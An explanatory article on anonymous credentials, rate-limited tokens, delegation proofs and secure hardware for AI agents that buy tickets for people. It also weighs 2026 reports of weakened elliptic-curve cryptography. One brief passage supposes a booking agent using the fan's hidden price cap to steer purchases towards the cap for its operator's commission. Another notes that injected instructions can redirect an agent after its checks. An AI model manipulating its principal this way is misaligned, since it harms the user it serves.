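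With 2048-bit RSA, the request and the reply are 256 bytes each, which comes to about 0.5 KB per token, or 500 KB for 1,000 requests. The total grows in proportion to the number of tokens, even if the fan never uses most of them. In a faster method, the *verifiable oblivious pseudorandom function* (VOPRF), the issuer applies a secret-keyed function to a blinded input. The messages are shorter, but their total size still grows with the number of tokens, and only someone with the issuer's secret key can check the tokens.

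The fan also can't safely use one token at two sites, because both would see the same k. To allow 100 requests at every site, the issuer would have to supply 100 tokens per site.

No one can withdraw the tokens once the fan has them, either. If Seller A notices an attack, it can refuse that request, but it can't tell which later tokens come from the same person. The issuer could change its key, but that would cancel everybody's tokens. Since Privacy Pass tokens are bearer tokens, a broker can also buy other people's unspent ones.

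### Proving possession of a signature

With an *anonymous credential*, the fan obtains one signature and never shows it. For each purchase, the phone instead proves in zero knowledge that it has a valid signature on a statement with certain properties. The proof is different each time, so the fan can use one credential for many purchases.

A general-purpose zero-knowledge proof can do this for an ordinary signature, as Google's Longfellow does for credentials in phone wallets. But ordinary signatures usually involve hash functions, and proving facts about a hash takes a lot of computation. The two main families of purpose-built schemes, Camenisch–Lysyanskaya signatures and BBS signatures, let the holder disguise the signature with a little algebra and prove the rest efficiently.

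Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya published their best-known scheme in 2002. A signature on two attributes, m₁ and m₂, consists of three numbers A, e and v that satisfy

Aᵉ × R₁^m₁ × R₂^m₂ × Sᵛ = Z (mod n)

Here n is the product of two secret primes, as in RSA, and R₁, R₂, S and Z are public. The issuer picks a new e for each signature, and only someone who knows the factors of n can compute the matching A. For each showing, the phone picks a random r and makes two replacements:

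A′ = A × Sʳ

v′ = v − e × r

The extra powers of S cancel, so the equation still holds, but A′ looks random. The phone sends A′ and proves that it knows values of e, v′, m₁ and m₂ that satisfy the equation. It can reveal m₁, for example "adult", and keep m₂ hidden.

BBS signatures take their name from Dan Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Hovav Shacham, whose 2004 work they build on. They use elliptic curves, which allow much shorter numbers than RSA. If the issuer's secret key is x, the signature consists of a number e and a point A:

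B = g × h₁^m₁ × h₂^m₂

A = B^(1/(x + e))

Each time the phone shows the credential, it picks a random r and sends A′ = Aʳ and Ā = Bʳ × A′^(−e). If the signature is genuine, Ā equals A′ˣ. Seller A can check this with the issuer's public key and a *pairing*, an operation on certain curves that compares exponents without revealing them. The phone also proves that it formed Ā from a real e and real attributes. A BBS signature is about 80 bytes, while one from the 2002 scheme is several hundred.

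One hidden attribute can be the fan's long-term secret, which the issuer signs without seeing it. The phone can then prove that it computed a nullifier from that secret. Some limit like this is necessary because a fan could otherwise lend one credential to a thousand agents, and nobody could tell that they shared it.

### Rate-limited credentials and credit tokens

Two newer designs build the limit into the credential. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specifies a credential (ARC) that can be used a fixed number of times. Nobody can link one use to another or to the credential's issue. Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) instead hold a balance that the server updates each time the holder spends from it.

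Suppose Seller A issues the fan an ACT credential worth four credits, one per ticket. The credential contains a random nullifier k and a balance C. To buy two tickets, the phone reveals k and proves that C − 2 is not negative, without revealing C. Seller A records k so that nobody can use the old credential again, and issues a new one with a fresh nullifier and a balance of C − 2.

The arithmetic wraps around, so 1 − 2 gives a huge positive number. The phone therefore has to prove that the new balance isn't negative, which it does by proving that it can write the balance with a fixed number of binary digits, as in 2 = 10₂. Cloudflare explains that the balance must also stay hidden, because a server that could see it could give one customer an unusual balance and recognise that customer on the next visit.

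| | ARC | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel use | Yes, up to the limit | No, each request must wait for the credential from the one before |
| Changing the limit later | No, the limit is fixed at issue | Yes, whenever the server returns a new credential |
| Who can verify | Only someone with the issuer's private key | Only someone with the issuer's private key |

In *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration*, Schlesinger notes that a server can give users different limits without weakening their privacy. He also counts the ban on parallel use as an advantage, because agents sharing one credential have to take turns. But an honest fan's agent also has to try sites one at a time. And if the connection drops after Seller A records k but before its reply arrives, the fan loses the remaining credits unless the seller can send the same reply again.

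Verifying these credentials requires the issuer's private key, which is a serious restriction for a ticket market. As with macaroons, anyone who can check a credential can also forge one. If Cloudflare issues the credentials, only websites that use Cloudflare can accept them. If a personhood issuer shared its key with fifty ticket sellers, one dishonest employee at any of them could forge credentials for an unlimited number of fake people. Cloudflare suggests that pairing-based schemes such as BBS could let anyone verify credentials, though less efficiently.

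Cloudflare measured all four methods, with ARC and ACT credentials that each allowed up to 1,000 uses. Its figures imply these totals for 1,000 uses:

| | Blind RSA | VOPRF | ARC | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data exchanged at issue | 512 KB | 64 KB | 0.7 KB | 0.3 KB |
| Data exchanged in use | 300 KB | 96 KB | 288 KB | 2,008 KB |
| Server time, issue and use | 2.7 s | 0.16 s | 0.74 s | 1.8 s |

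ARC and ACT save nearly all the data exchanged when credentials are issued, but ACT then exchanges far more data than blind RSA if the fan uses the whole allowance. VOPRF tokens require the least work from the server. Flexible limits and reuse at different sites are better reasons to choose ARC or ACT.

ARC alone doesn't let a site cut off an abusive user before they reach the limit. Cloudflare proposes requiring a Privacy Pass token with each showing and issuing the next token only after an acceptable request. The holder then can't make requests in parallel, and one refusal locks them out of every participating site. Another proposal uses ARC to allow each holder one first visit to each site, where they receive an ACT balance valid only for that site. The site deducts more credits for suspicious requests than for ordinary ones, so it can judge a pattern of behaviour rather than a single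 request.

Neither design is a finished standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force's Privacy Pass group adopted an earlier ARC draft, *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*, in October 2025, on condition that a panel of cryptographers approve it before it completes the group's final review. The later document by Yun and colleagues expired in September 2026, and the task force's website lists it as "Dead". Cloudflare Research's *ACT Demo* is a working demonstration of ACT in which visitors request and spend credits. Schlesinger reports that Cloudflare and Google are exploring using ACT to limit AI agents.

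### Four uses at every site

ARC enforces its limit with numbered tags. Slightly simplified, the phone computes each one from the fan's secret s, the site's context and a number i:

tag = F(s, context, i), where i is 0, 1, 2 or 3

It also proves that s is the secret in a valid credential and that i is below the limit of four. These might be the fan's tags:

| i | Tag at Seller A | Tag at Seller B |
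|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52e1 | 8d30 |
| 1 | b07c | 1fa6 |
| 2 | 19da | c742 |
| 3 | e4f8 | 60b9 |

The agent sends one tag for each ticket. To buy a fifth ticket from Seller A, it would have to reuse one of the four numbers. That would produce a tag the seller has already stored, so the seller would refuse the request.

With one nullifier per concert, Seller A could enforce its limit only by seeing which purchases came from the same person. Numbered tags let it enforce the limit without this loss of privacy. If the fan buys the tickets separately, Seller A sees four unrelated codes that could equally well have come from four people.

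However, the fan has another four tags at Seller B. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ARC* (Yun and Wood, 2025) applies the limit separately to each origin's context, so a credential with a limit of N allows N × M uses across M sites. With a limit of four, a fan could get 200 tickets from fifty sellers. This is reasonable if each site wants to protect its own servers, but it doesn't work for a promoter who wants to limit each person to four seats at a concert across all sellers.

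The promoter could have all the sellers use the same context, "concert, 12 June". The fan would then have only four tags in total. But the sellers would need to share a list of the tags already used, and each update to it would have to be indivisible, as with a shared spending cap.

A shared list of random tags reveals less than a shared list of orders. The fan's bank could enforce the $300 cap by issuing an ACT credential with 300 credits, one for each dollar. If the agent sent two orders at once, both would contain the same tag, called a nullifier, and the shared list would allow only one. Whoever kept the list would see tags, amounts and times, but would have no record of which purchases were the fan's. But each seller would need the bank's private key to check the credential, and a bank is unlikely to share that key.

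### What cryptography leaves exposed

An unlinkable credential doesn't hide the network address it is sent from. If the agent runs on the fan's laptop, Seller A and Seller B both see the fan's home connection. Running the agent in an operator's data centre makes the fan harder to single out, since Cloudflare expects many agents there to share a small range of addresses and run identical software. The operator still knows whose agent it is, though. A relay between the agent and the seller can hide the address from the seller, provided the relay and the operator don't pool their records.

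Timing can weaken the privacy of a blind signature even if nobody breaks the cryptography. Suppose the issuer signs a token for the fan at 10:00:01 and Seller A accepts one at 10:00:02. If the issuer signed tokens for only three people that minute, the anonymity set is probably three, even if the issuer has millions of customers. The fan's software can avoid this by collecting tokens well in advance and waiting a random time before using them. During a popular ticket sale, though, the fan may miss the tickets by waiting.

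Account state, such as a saved card or a login cookie, often links purchases more directly. Public information in a credential can also link them. For example, if the issuer gives each fan a slightly different expiry time, that time works like a serial number. Giving everyone who enrols in the same week the same expiry date would prevent this.

Agents that publish text can also reveal their principals through writing style. Software can compare the vocabulary, punctuation and habits of two supposedly unconnected accounts. Having a model rewrite everything may disguise the fan's style, but it will leave the home town, opinions and favourite bands. Even a ticket order can be distinctive if the agent always asks for two aisle seats near an exit.

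### What a break in the mathematics would do

In the small RSA example, anyone can factor 3233 into 61 × 53, calculate d = 2753 and sign messages as the issuer. With a 2048-bit number, no known attack can do this on an ordinary computer in a practical time. If someone found one, they could *forge new credentials*. A broker could create credentials for 10,000 people who do not exist, and all of them would pass Seller A's checks.

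Unlinkability would make the forgeries harder to remove from use. An issuer of ordinary credentials could keep a list of serial numbers and reject any credential whose number wasn't on it. With anonymous credentials, neither the issuer nor the seller could tell a forged showing from a genuine one, so the issuer would have to change its key and give every holder a new credential.

The *exposure of past holders* is a separate danger. Changing the key would not repair it, because sellers may have kept records for years. Blind RSA signatures don't create this danger, because breaking RSA would give an attacker the private exponent, which the issuer already has and cannot use to link tokens. The disguised signatures in Camenisch–Lysyanskaya and BBS showings also hide the holder, even from someone with unlimited computing power.

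ARC's tags are more vulnerable. For a group element T derived from the site's context, ARC computes

tag = T^(1/(s + i))

Recovering an exponent from a result like this is the *discrete logarithm* problem. Someone who could solve it for this curve could recover s from one tag and compute the fan's tags at every site. The tags wouldn't directly reveal a name, but if one purchase had a delivery address, the others would be tied to it too. ACT uses a fresh random nullifier each time, so its tags contain no long-lived secret. A nullifier made with a hash function, H(secret, context), would also remain secure if elliptic-curve cryptography were broken.

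A credential can't protect information that leaks from the connection. Eavesdroppers may record encrypted orders now and read the names and addresses in them years later, when they can break the method that set up the encryption.

### The findings of November and December 2026

On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) stated that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography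 that protects the internet.

None of these statements identifies an algorithm. The best public clue is a list from the US National Security Agency (NSA) of methods that operators should look for in their systems. It includes pairing-based cryptography and elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, but not RSA. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that the common 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, and takes the continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI systems have made no progress on factoring.

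Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less convinced, because earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and RSA with at least 3072 bits, so the same choices might have appeared without any new attack. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, relays a report by the security writer Bruce Schneier that a reliable source called the 256-bit curve P-256 "broken", a word that cryptographers also use when an attack is impractical. Together with the list, this report makes it reasonable to assume for now that 256-bit curves have a weakness, but its severity is unknown. In *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), int08h asks whether the weakness extends to VOPRFs and pairings, and finds no public paper that answers the question.

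For credential schemes, the list has these implications:

| Scheme | Mathematics | Position on the NSA's list |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass with blind RSA | RSA, 2048 bits | Not listed, but the NSA recommends 3072 bits and allows 2048 only for older systems |
| Privacy Pass with VOPRF | P-384 in the standard version | Not listed |
| Camenisch–Lysyanskaya, 2002 | A product of two primes, as in RSA | Not listed |
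| ARC and ACT, as Cloudflare tested them | ristretto255, a group built on a 256-bit curve | The underlying curve is outside the two that the NSA accepts |
| BBS | Curves with pairings | Listed |

BBS would let any seller verify a credential without being able to forge one, but it depends on pairings, a type of cryptography that the NSA tells operators to look for. Semaphore's zero-knowledge proofs also use pairings. If the weakness does extend to these curves but an attack takes substantial resources, the issuer's key is the obvious target, because breaking it would let an attacker invent any number of people instead of impersonating a single fan.

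Replacing the affected schemes will be harder than replacing ordinary signatures. NIST (2026) remains confident in its post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist future quantum computers, and urges organisations to adopt them faster. Those standards include a signature scheme, ML-DSA, whose signatures, like ordinary ones, are the same string at every showing. An issuer that simply switched to it would protect itself against forgery but make its holders trackable. A zero-knowledge proof could hide the signature, but the proof would also have to resist quantum computers and would probably be much less efficient than a BBS showing. Researchers have designed post-quantum anonymous credentials, but there is no established standard for them.

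Many of those designs rely on *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions, as ML-DSA does. In separate work published on 30 November, Anthropic described a quantum attack on some lattices with additional algebraic structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, found that against NIST's standards the attack needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the attack has an advantage over earlier ones only at sizes far larger than the standards use. CIRG expects the attack to improve, but considers Anthropic's other results evidence in favour of lattices without the extra structure. These are less efficient, which matters for credentials because a phone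 has to compute a new proof each time it shows one.

CIRG also recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. A personhood issuer could sign each credential with both a lattice scheme and an older one, and sellers could require proof of both signatures. A forger would then have to break both schemes. But the combination would protect the fan's privacy only as well as the weaker of the two, because either proof would expose the fan's past purchases if it ever revealed its holder.

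## Delegating authority without revealing who delegated it

An anonymous credential protects the fan when the fan's own phone shows it to Seller A. But the fan may never deal with Seller A directly. Suppose an issuer certifies that the fan is a real person, and the fan asks an assistant for tickets. The assistant passes the job to a booking agent, which leaves the checkout to a payment agent. The payment agent has no credential from the issuer, so it must show that its authority traces back to someone the issuer checked and that no one expanded it along the way.

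The ordinary way to do this is to show every step. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a delegation credential lists the human owner's identifier as its issuer and the agent's identifier as its subject, along with limits such as trades of up to $50,000 between two dates. Saavedra Martinez (2026), in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, has the verifier check an ordered chain of such grants, which links the acting agent to a trusted root. The payment agent's chain might look like this:

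| Signed by | Given to | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Fan | Assistant | 2 tickets in Chicago on 12 June, up to $150 each, until Friday |
| Assistant | Booking agent | The same, but only at Seller A and until Thursday |
| Booking agent | Payment agent | The same, but only for the next hour |

Seller A needs to know only that the last permission covers the order. The chain also gives it the fan's public key, the names of the assistant and the booking agent, and the most the fan will pay. If the fan used a fresh key for each seller, Seller A would still learn the rest, which might single out the fan if few others use the same combination of assistant, booking agent and price limit.

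The fan could avoid the chain by giving the payment agent the secret behind the anonymous credential. Seller A would then see an ordinary anonymous purchase, but the agent could do anything the fan can do, at any seller. *Practical Delegatable Anonymous Credentials From Equivalence Class Signatures* (Mir, Slamanig and colleagues, 2023) compares this to a manager giving a secretary a signing key. The secretary can then sign any document in the manager's name, and the manager can stop this only by cancelling the whole credential.

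### Anonymous credentials that a holder can pass on

With a *delegatable anonymous credential*, the holder can issue a credential to someone else without revealing who issued it. Chase and Lysyanskaya built the first such system in 2006, in *On Signatures of Knowledge*. In their example, university employees open campus doors anonymously. An employee can give a visitor a guest pass, and the visitor can give a pass to a taxi driver. Each of them can tell that the pass originated with the university and how many delegations separate it from the university, but not who issued it.

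The pass is a signature that shows only that its signer holds a valid credential. The visitor uses the guest pass as the secret for signing the driver's pass. Each new proof must therefore show that the previous proof passes verification, so the proof size grows exponentially with the number of steps. If each proof were 100 times as long as the one inside it, three steps would multiply the length by a million. Chase and Lysyanskaya acknowledged that their solution was too inefficient for practical use.

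Belenkiy, Camenisch and colleagues, in *Randomizable Proofs and Delegatable Anonymous Credentials*, reduced this to growth in proportion to the length of the chain. They used *commitments*, which fix a value while hiding it. Anyone who holds one of their proofs can turn it into a fresh proof about fresh commitments to the same values, without knowing what those values are. For the concert, the process would be:

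1. The issuer gives the fan a commitment to the fan's secret key, with a proof that the issuer approved the key inside it.
2. The fan disguises both and adds a second proof, which shows that the owner of the first commitment approved the assistant's key.
3. The assistant disguises the whole set again before passing it on or showing it, so nobody can match it to what the fan sent.

The cryptography doesn't reveal the fan's identity, even to the assistant. The way the proofs fit together also prevents an attacker from combining pieces of two chains into a third. But each step adds its own proof, and the seller has to check them all.

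In 2017, Camenisch, Drijvers and Dubovitskaya made delegation much faster by hiding the chain only from the verifier. Every recipient can still read the earlier keys, signatures and attributes, so the payment agent would see the fan's key and the assistant's name.

In 2019, Crites and Lysyanskaya proposed *mercurial signatures*, which let a holder disguise the public keys in a chain and adjust the signatures to match. Griffy, Lysyanskaya and colleagues, in *Delegatable Anonymous Credentials From Mercurial Signatures With Stronger Privacy*, explain a weakness in this scheme. Suppose the assistant's secret key is the pair x₁, x₂ and its public key is

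(g^x₁, g^x₂)

A later holder disguises the public key by raising both parts to a random power r. Outsiders can't match the result to the original, but the assistant can recognize its own key by raising the first part to the power 1/x₁ and the second to 1/x₂. Both results equal gʳ if the key is its own and differ from each other otherwise. If the assistant's operator obtained Seller A's records, it could therefore pick out the purchases the assistant had passed on, and it may know which fan each one was for.

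Griffy and colleagues fix this by starting the two parts from different public values, g₁ and g₂. The assistant's test then gives g₁ʳ and g₂ʳ, which look unrelated to anyone who doesn't know how g₁ and g₂ are connected. Whoever generates these values must not keep that connection, so the design lets many parties contribute to them in turn, and the connection stays hidden as long as one contributor is honest. *Non-Interactive Threshold Mercurial Signatures with Applications to Threshold DAC* (Griffy, Jankovic and colleagues, 2025) extends mercurial signatures to keys that several parties share.

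Mir and colleagues instead extend a single signature at each step, so the signature stays the same size. The holder still shows one commitment per level and stores some random data for each. A delegator can limit how many more times others may pass on the credential. Mir and colleagues describe the scheme's anonymity as strong, but Griffy and colleagues say it fails if the root issuer colludes with one delegator in the chain.

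| Scheme | What the last agent learns about earlier steps | Size of each showing |
|---|---|---|
| Chase and Lysyanskaya | How many there were | Exponential in the number of steps |
| Belenkiy and colleagues | How many there were | Proportional to the number of steps |
| Camenisch and others, 2017 | All keys and attributes | Proportional to the number of steps |
| Mir and colleagues | How many there were | Proportional to the number of steps |

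The number of steps in the chain can reveal which assistant the fan has, for example if the seller knows that only one popular assistant uses chains of exactly three.

### Proof-Carrying Credentials

*PCC* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes both the growing overhead and the leak to the last holder having to keep the chain. Its Proof-Carrying Credentials replace the chain with one proof that each delegator updates. These proofs are *recursive*, meaning that each new proof shows that the previous one was valid and that one more step followed the rules. Checking the newest proof therefore checks every step.

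Applied to the concert, it works as follows:

1. The issuer signs z₀, a commitment to the fan's public key and permissions A₀, and produces a proof π₀ that its signature is valid.
2. The fan signs z₁, a commitment to the assistant's key and permissions A₁. The fan's software then produces π₁, which shows that π₀ was valid, that the fan signed this handover and that A₁ is no wider than A₀.
3. The assistant receives z₁, π₁, its own permissions and the random number that opens z₁. It doesn't receive the fan's signature or π₀.
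4. The assistant and the booking agent each repeat the second step, so the payment agent ends up with z₃ and π₃.
5. The payment agent makes a final proof that it has the key inside z₃ and that A₃ covers what it wants to show. It ties the proof to this order and to a fresh number from Seller A.

Seller A checks the final proof against the issuer's public key. It sees the disclosed permissions but no intermediate keys, and it can't tell whether the chain had one step or sixteen.

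The rule for the permissions is the usual one for attenuation:

A₃ ⊆ A₂ ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀

This works if each item in the set allows something, such as "may buy from Seller A". It fails if an item is a restriction, such as "no more than $150", because an agent could delete the restriction and still have a subset. Wang and colleagues' general definition also allows other orderings, so a designer could treat a $120 limit as narrower than a $150 limit. The designer has to choose the ordering correctly, because the proof will enforce whatever ordering it contains.

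Wang and colleagues distinguish hiding the chain from the verifier and hiding it from the holder. To define hiding from the holder, they imagine an attacker who prepares two histories that end with the same handover to the same agent. Someone picks one at random and completes the handover. The attacker sees everything the agent receives and must guess which history was used. The credential hides its history if no feasible attacker can guess noticeably better than chance.

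The paper's example is a lending service in which the right to borrow passes through several firms before it reaches a manager. A manager who can see the earlier firms can bypass one of them to keep more of the fees. Similarly, a booking agent might try to deal with fans directly if it could see which assistants the fans came from. But the agent still knows who handed it the job, and that party can always tell it who the others were.

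The scheme doesn't enforce the seller's limit of four tickets per person. The seller gets no key or pseudonym, so it can't recognise a fan who returns with a new payment agent. Belenkiy and colleagues suggest applying existing limits on anonymous credentials to the last holder in the chain, but here that would count payment agents, and a fan can have any number of them. The fan could instead compute the concert's nullifier before delegating and include it in the permissions, but the design would need a new rule requiring each proof to show that nobody had dropped or replaced the nullifier.

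### Measurements

Wang and colleagues tested chains of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 delegations on a desktop computer. They built a conventional version and one meant to resist quantum computers. The results were nearly the same at every length:

| | Conventional | Post-quantum |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the final proof | 7.344 KB | 157.9 KB |
| Time to check it | About 36 ms | 3.8 ms |
| Time for each delegation | 4.4–4.8 s | 1.03 s |

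If 100,000 buyers arrived at once, checking their proofs would take a single processor core about an hour with the conventional version and just over six minutes with the post-quantum one. However, the post-quantum proofs would total nearly 16 GB, compared with 0.7 GB for the conventional ones.

The fan's three delegations would take about 14 seconds in the conventional version and three seconds in the post-quantum one. The agents could do this before the sale opens, but the payment agent has to make the last proof during the sale. In separate tests with a similar post-quantum proof system, making the last proof took between 0.9 and 1.9 seconds with 16 processor threads. Under the stricter of the two settings, proving the whole chain was faster when it had no more than two delegations. For short chains, the main reason to use the new design is privacy.

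The tests involved no AI agents and did not cover network delays, revocation or deployment across several organisations. The post-quantum version's parameters were chosen to target "128-bit" security, but that level has not been established. The security proofs assume that the recursive proof system meets stronger conditions than ordinary soundness.

The post-quantum version also assumes that the signer keeps track of which keys it has used, because each key is safe to use only once. This assumption matters especially for agents. If an operator starts two copies of an agent from the same backup, both might sign with the same key, and an attacker who saw both signatures might be able to forge a third.

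### Proving that an order satisfies a hidden policy

A valid chain shows that the payment agent has some permission. Seller A also needs to know that this order falls within it. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, describe a zero-knowledge proof for this purpose. The public part consists of the agent's identifier, a hash of the request, a hash of the circumstances, the policy's identifier, a single-use number and the time. The agent keeps its secret key and the private facts that the policy depends on, and proves four things:

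- Its secret key matches the identifier, so another agent can't use the proof.
- The request matches its hash, so nobody can reuse the proof for a different order.
- The circumstances match their hash.
- The request satisfies the policy, given the private facts and the circumstances.

For the concert, the policy could be "the price is no higher than the cap", with the cap as one of the private facts.

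As written, these conditions don't require anyone to have signed the private facts. A dishonest agent could enter a cap of $10,000, so the policy would have to include a check of the fan's signature. The public identifiers also limit privacy. Two proofs from the same agent carry the same agent identifier. A policy written for one fan would identify that fan wherever it appeared, so many fans would have to share a standard policy and differ only in the hidden values.

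Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández built a simpler prototype that leaves out the circumstances. It took 352 ms to produce a proof and 309 ms to check one, including the time to start the software. They didn't test it on chains of agents, but they suggest handling those with recursive proofs like those Wang and colleagues use.

### Proof of permission and proof of action

Suppose the agent proves that the fan's mandate allows two tickets at $140, and the seller's checkout software then charges for two at $450. The proof is still valid because it concerns the order the agent submitted. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández separate *authorisation evidence*, which shows that a request satisfied a policy, from *execution evidence*, which shows what a system then did. Better mathematics can't turn the agent's proof into execution evidence, because the agent makes the proof before the charge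 happens.

Even if the system carries out exactly the approved request, circumstances may change between the check and the action. The fan might cancel the mandate a second after the check, or the venue might move the concert to another night. ChainIT's single-use credentials narrow this gap for payments, because the last check and the payment happen together. Other actions require separate evidence, such as a signed receipt or a report from secure hardware.

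*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) deals with how investigators can find out, after something has gone wrong, which operator released a particular output and whether the previous operator had authorised that handover. A credential issued beforehand can't establish this, because an injected instruction may change the agent's behaviour after it has passed every check. A signature on the output shows who released it, but not that it was harmless.

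This evidence conflicts with the purpose of Proof-Carrying Credentials. If the booking agent bought the wrong tickets, the fan would want a record that identifies the agent, but the seller's proof deliberately omits its identity. Each agent could keep its own signed record of the handovers it took part in, and investigators could ask each agent for its record in turn. But an agent that had done something wrong might have deleted its record, which is one reason some designs add identity escrow.

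### Narrow permissions and small crowds

A narrow permission protects the fan from a hijacked agent, but it can also identify the fan. Suppose 1,000,000 people hold credentials from the same issuer, and the payment agent reveals three details of its permission:

| Revealed | Share of holders with the same value | Holders left |
|---|---|---|
| City: Chicago | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| Price cap: $150 | 1 in 20 | 500 |
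| Date: 12 June | 1 in 30 | About 17 |

The credential is still unlinkable in the cryptographic sense, but the fan's anonymity set has shrunk from a million people to about 17. If Seller B sees the same three values the next day, it can guess that the buyer is the same person.

The calculation assumes that the details are independent, which they rarely are. People in Chicago are more likely than others to have allowed the date of a Chicago concert. If one in three of them had done so, about 167 people would remain. An unusual combination, such as a $1,000 cap in a small town, might leave only one person. The fan's software can't easily warn the fan about this, because no one has a list of everyone's permissions to count how many match.

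Some details leak even when the holder hides every attribute. Mir and colleagues give the example of a mobile driving licence used to prove age. The verifier has to know which authority signed it, and that reveals roughly where the holder lives. A delegatable credential could hide the local office and show only the national authority above it.

The price cap is easier to protect, because Seller A doesn't need to know it. The agent can prove that $140 is within the cap. If 60% of holders have a cap of at least $140, the arithmetic becomes

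1,000,000 × 1/100 × 0.6 × 1/30 = 200

The fan is now one of 200 people instead of 17, and the permission is just as narrow. The agent could likewise prove only that 12 June is among the dates the fan allowed. In Wang and colleagues' conventional version, proofs about ranges and list membership are the same size as simpler proofs. Mir and colleagues' scheme can only reveal or hide an attribute, so a fan using it could get separate attributes for "at least $100", "at least $150" and so on, and reveal only the one that the price requires.

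This avoids only part of the loss. A buyer who proves that a $900 seat is within the cap belongs to a much smaller group than one who buys a $40 seat. A seller that sets a separate price for each buyer can also search for the cap. It offers the tickets at $200, sees that the agent can't produce a proof, tries $100, and keeps halving the range where the cap could be. Ten offers are enough to find any whole-dollar cap up to $1,024. The agent can prevent this by insisting on a published price and proving only once per order.

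The agents know the cap even when it is hidden from the seller, because each one has to know its own permissions to prove anything about them. A booking agent whose operator earns a commission on the price could use the cap to steer the fan towards seats at $149.

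## Secure hardware and remote attestation

The booking agent runs on its operator's servers, where an administrator can normally read any program's memory, replace its files and edit its logs. The administrator could therefore learn the fan's price cap without breaking any cryptography. They could also copy the agent's signing key and place orders from any computer, or leave the key alone and remove the check against the mandate from the software that decides when to sign. If they also rewrote the record of what the agent signed, the fan would have trouble proving any of this had happened.

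### A key that nobody can copy

Suppose the operator keeps the agent's key in a security chip. The chip generates the key, never releases it, and signs messages that software sends to it. An administrator can write an order for two tickets at $450, send it to the chip and get a valid signature without seeing the key. Seller A can't tell this signature from one that the agent requested.

Protecting the key from copying still limits the damage. A thief with a copy can use it anywhere until somebody revokes it, while an intruder who can only request signatures can no longer do so after losing access to the machine. But the chip also needs to restrict who can request signatures. The Agent Authenticator refuses requests from programs it didn't launch, but an administrator can defeat this check. Ganesan mentions a proposal in which the chip's keys work only while a verified user is present at the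 machine. That would suit an employee's laptop better than an agent that buys tickets when the fan is away.

A key that doesn't require anyone to be present can instead be tied to particular software. The chip or processor then lets only an approved program use the key, and someone can check remotely which program that is.

### Security chips, phones and trusted execution environments

A *trusted platform module* (TPM) is a small security chip found in most recent PCs and servers. Besides storing keys, it keeps a record of the software that the computer has started. Each stage of the start-up process hashes the next stage before running it and sends the hash to the chip, which updates a register:

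new value = H(old value, hash of next program)

Software can add to the register in this way but can't set it to a value of its choice. The owner can configure a key to work only when the register has a certain value, so a computer that started with altered software can't use the key. But the TPM doesn't protect the approved software once it is running, and an administrator may be able to read its memory.

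Phones have similar hardware, such as Apple's Secure Enclave and Android's StrongBox, which can also require a fingerprint or PIN before each signature. This makes a phone a good place to keep the key the fan uses to approve purchases.

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) protects software while it runs. The processor encrypts part of the computer's memory and blocks other programs, including the operating system, from reading it. Intel's SGX protects a selected part of a program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own operating system, which makes existing software easier to move into the TEE. Arm has a similar design, CCA, but *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) tested it on an emulator because no production hardware was available.

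| Hardware | Prevents copying of the key | Hides running software from an administrator | Possible use for the concert |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | Yes | No | The key of an agent on the fan's laptop |
| Phone key store | Yes | No | The fan's approvals |
| TEE | Yes, if its isolation holds | Yes, if its isolation holds | An agent on an operator's server |

### Remote attestation, step by step

Suppose an auditor has examined the agent's software and published its hash, 6c09. The fan wants to send payment details to the operator's server only if it is running that version in a TEE. The process has five steps:

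1. **Measurement.** When the operator starts the virtual machine, the processor's trusted firmware hashes its initial contents and stores the result where the operator should be unable to change it.
2. **Challenge.** The fan's phone sends a fresh random number, so that the operator can't answer with an old report.
3. **Report.** The agent's software creates a new key pair. The hardware then signs a report that contains the measurement, the firmware version, settings such as whether debugging is on, the random number and the new public key.
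4. **Appraisal.** The phone, or a verification service that the fan trusts, checks the signature through a chain of certificates that leads back to Intel or AMD. It also checks the random number and compares the measurement and settings with the approved ones.
5. **Key release.** If everything matches, the phone encrypts the payment details with the public key from the report. Only the software inside the TEE has the private key to decrypt them.

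If the operator had added a line that copies every order to its marketing department, the measurement would be different, perhaps f21b, and the phone would not send the payment details.

Ganesan's design uses the same process for agents in the cloud. A key service gives an agent its keys only after the measurement matches, and each credential lasts for one task. If the fan moves a job from a laptop to the cloud, the cloud agent gets a fresh credential under a narrower mandate, and the laptop's key stays on the laptop.

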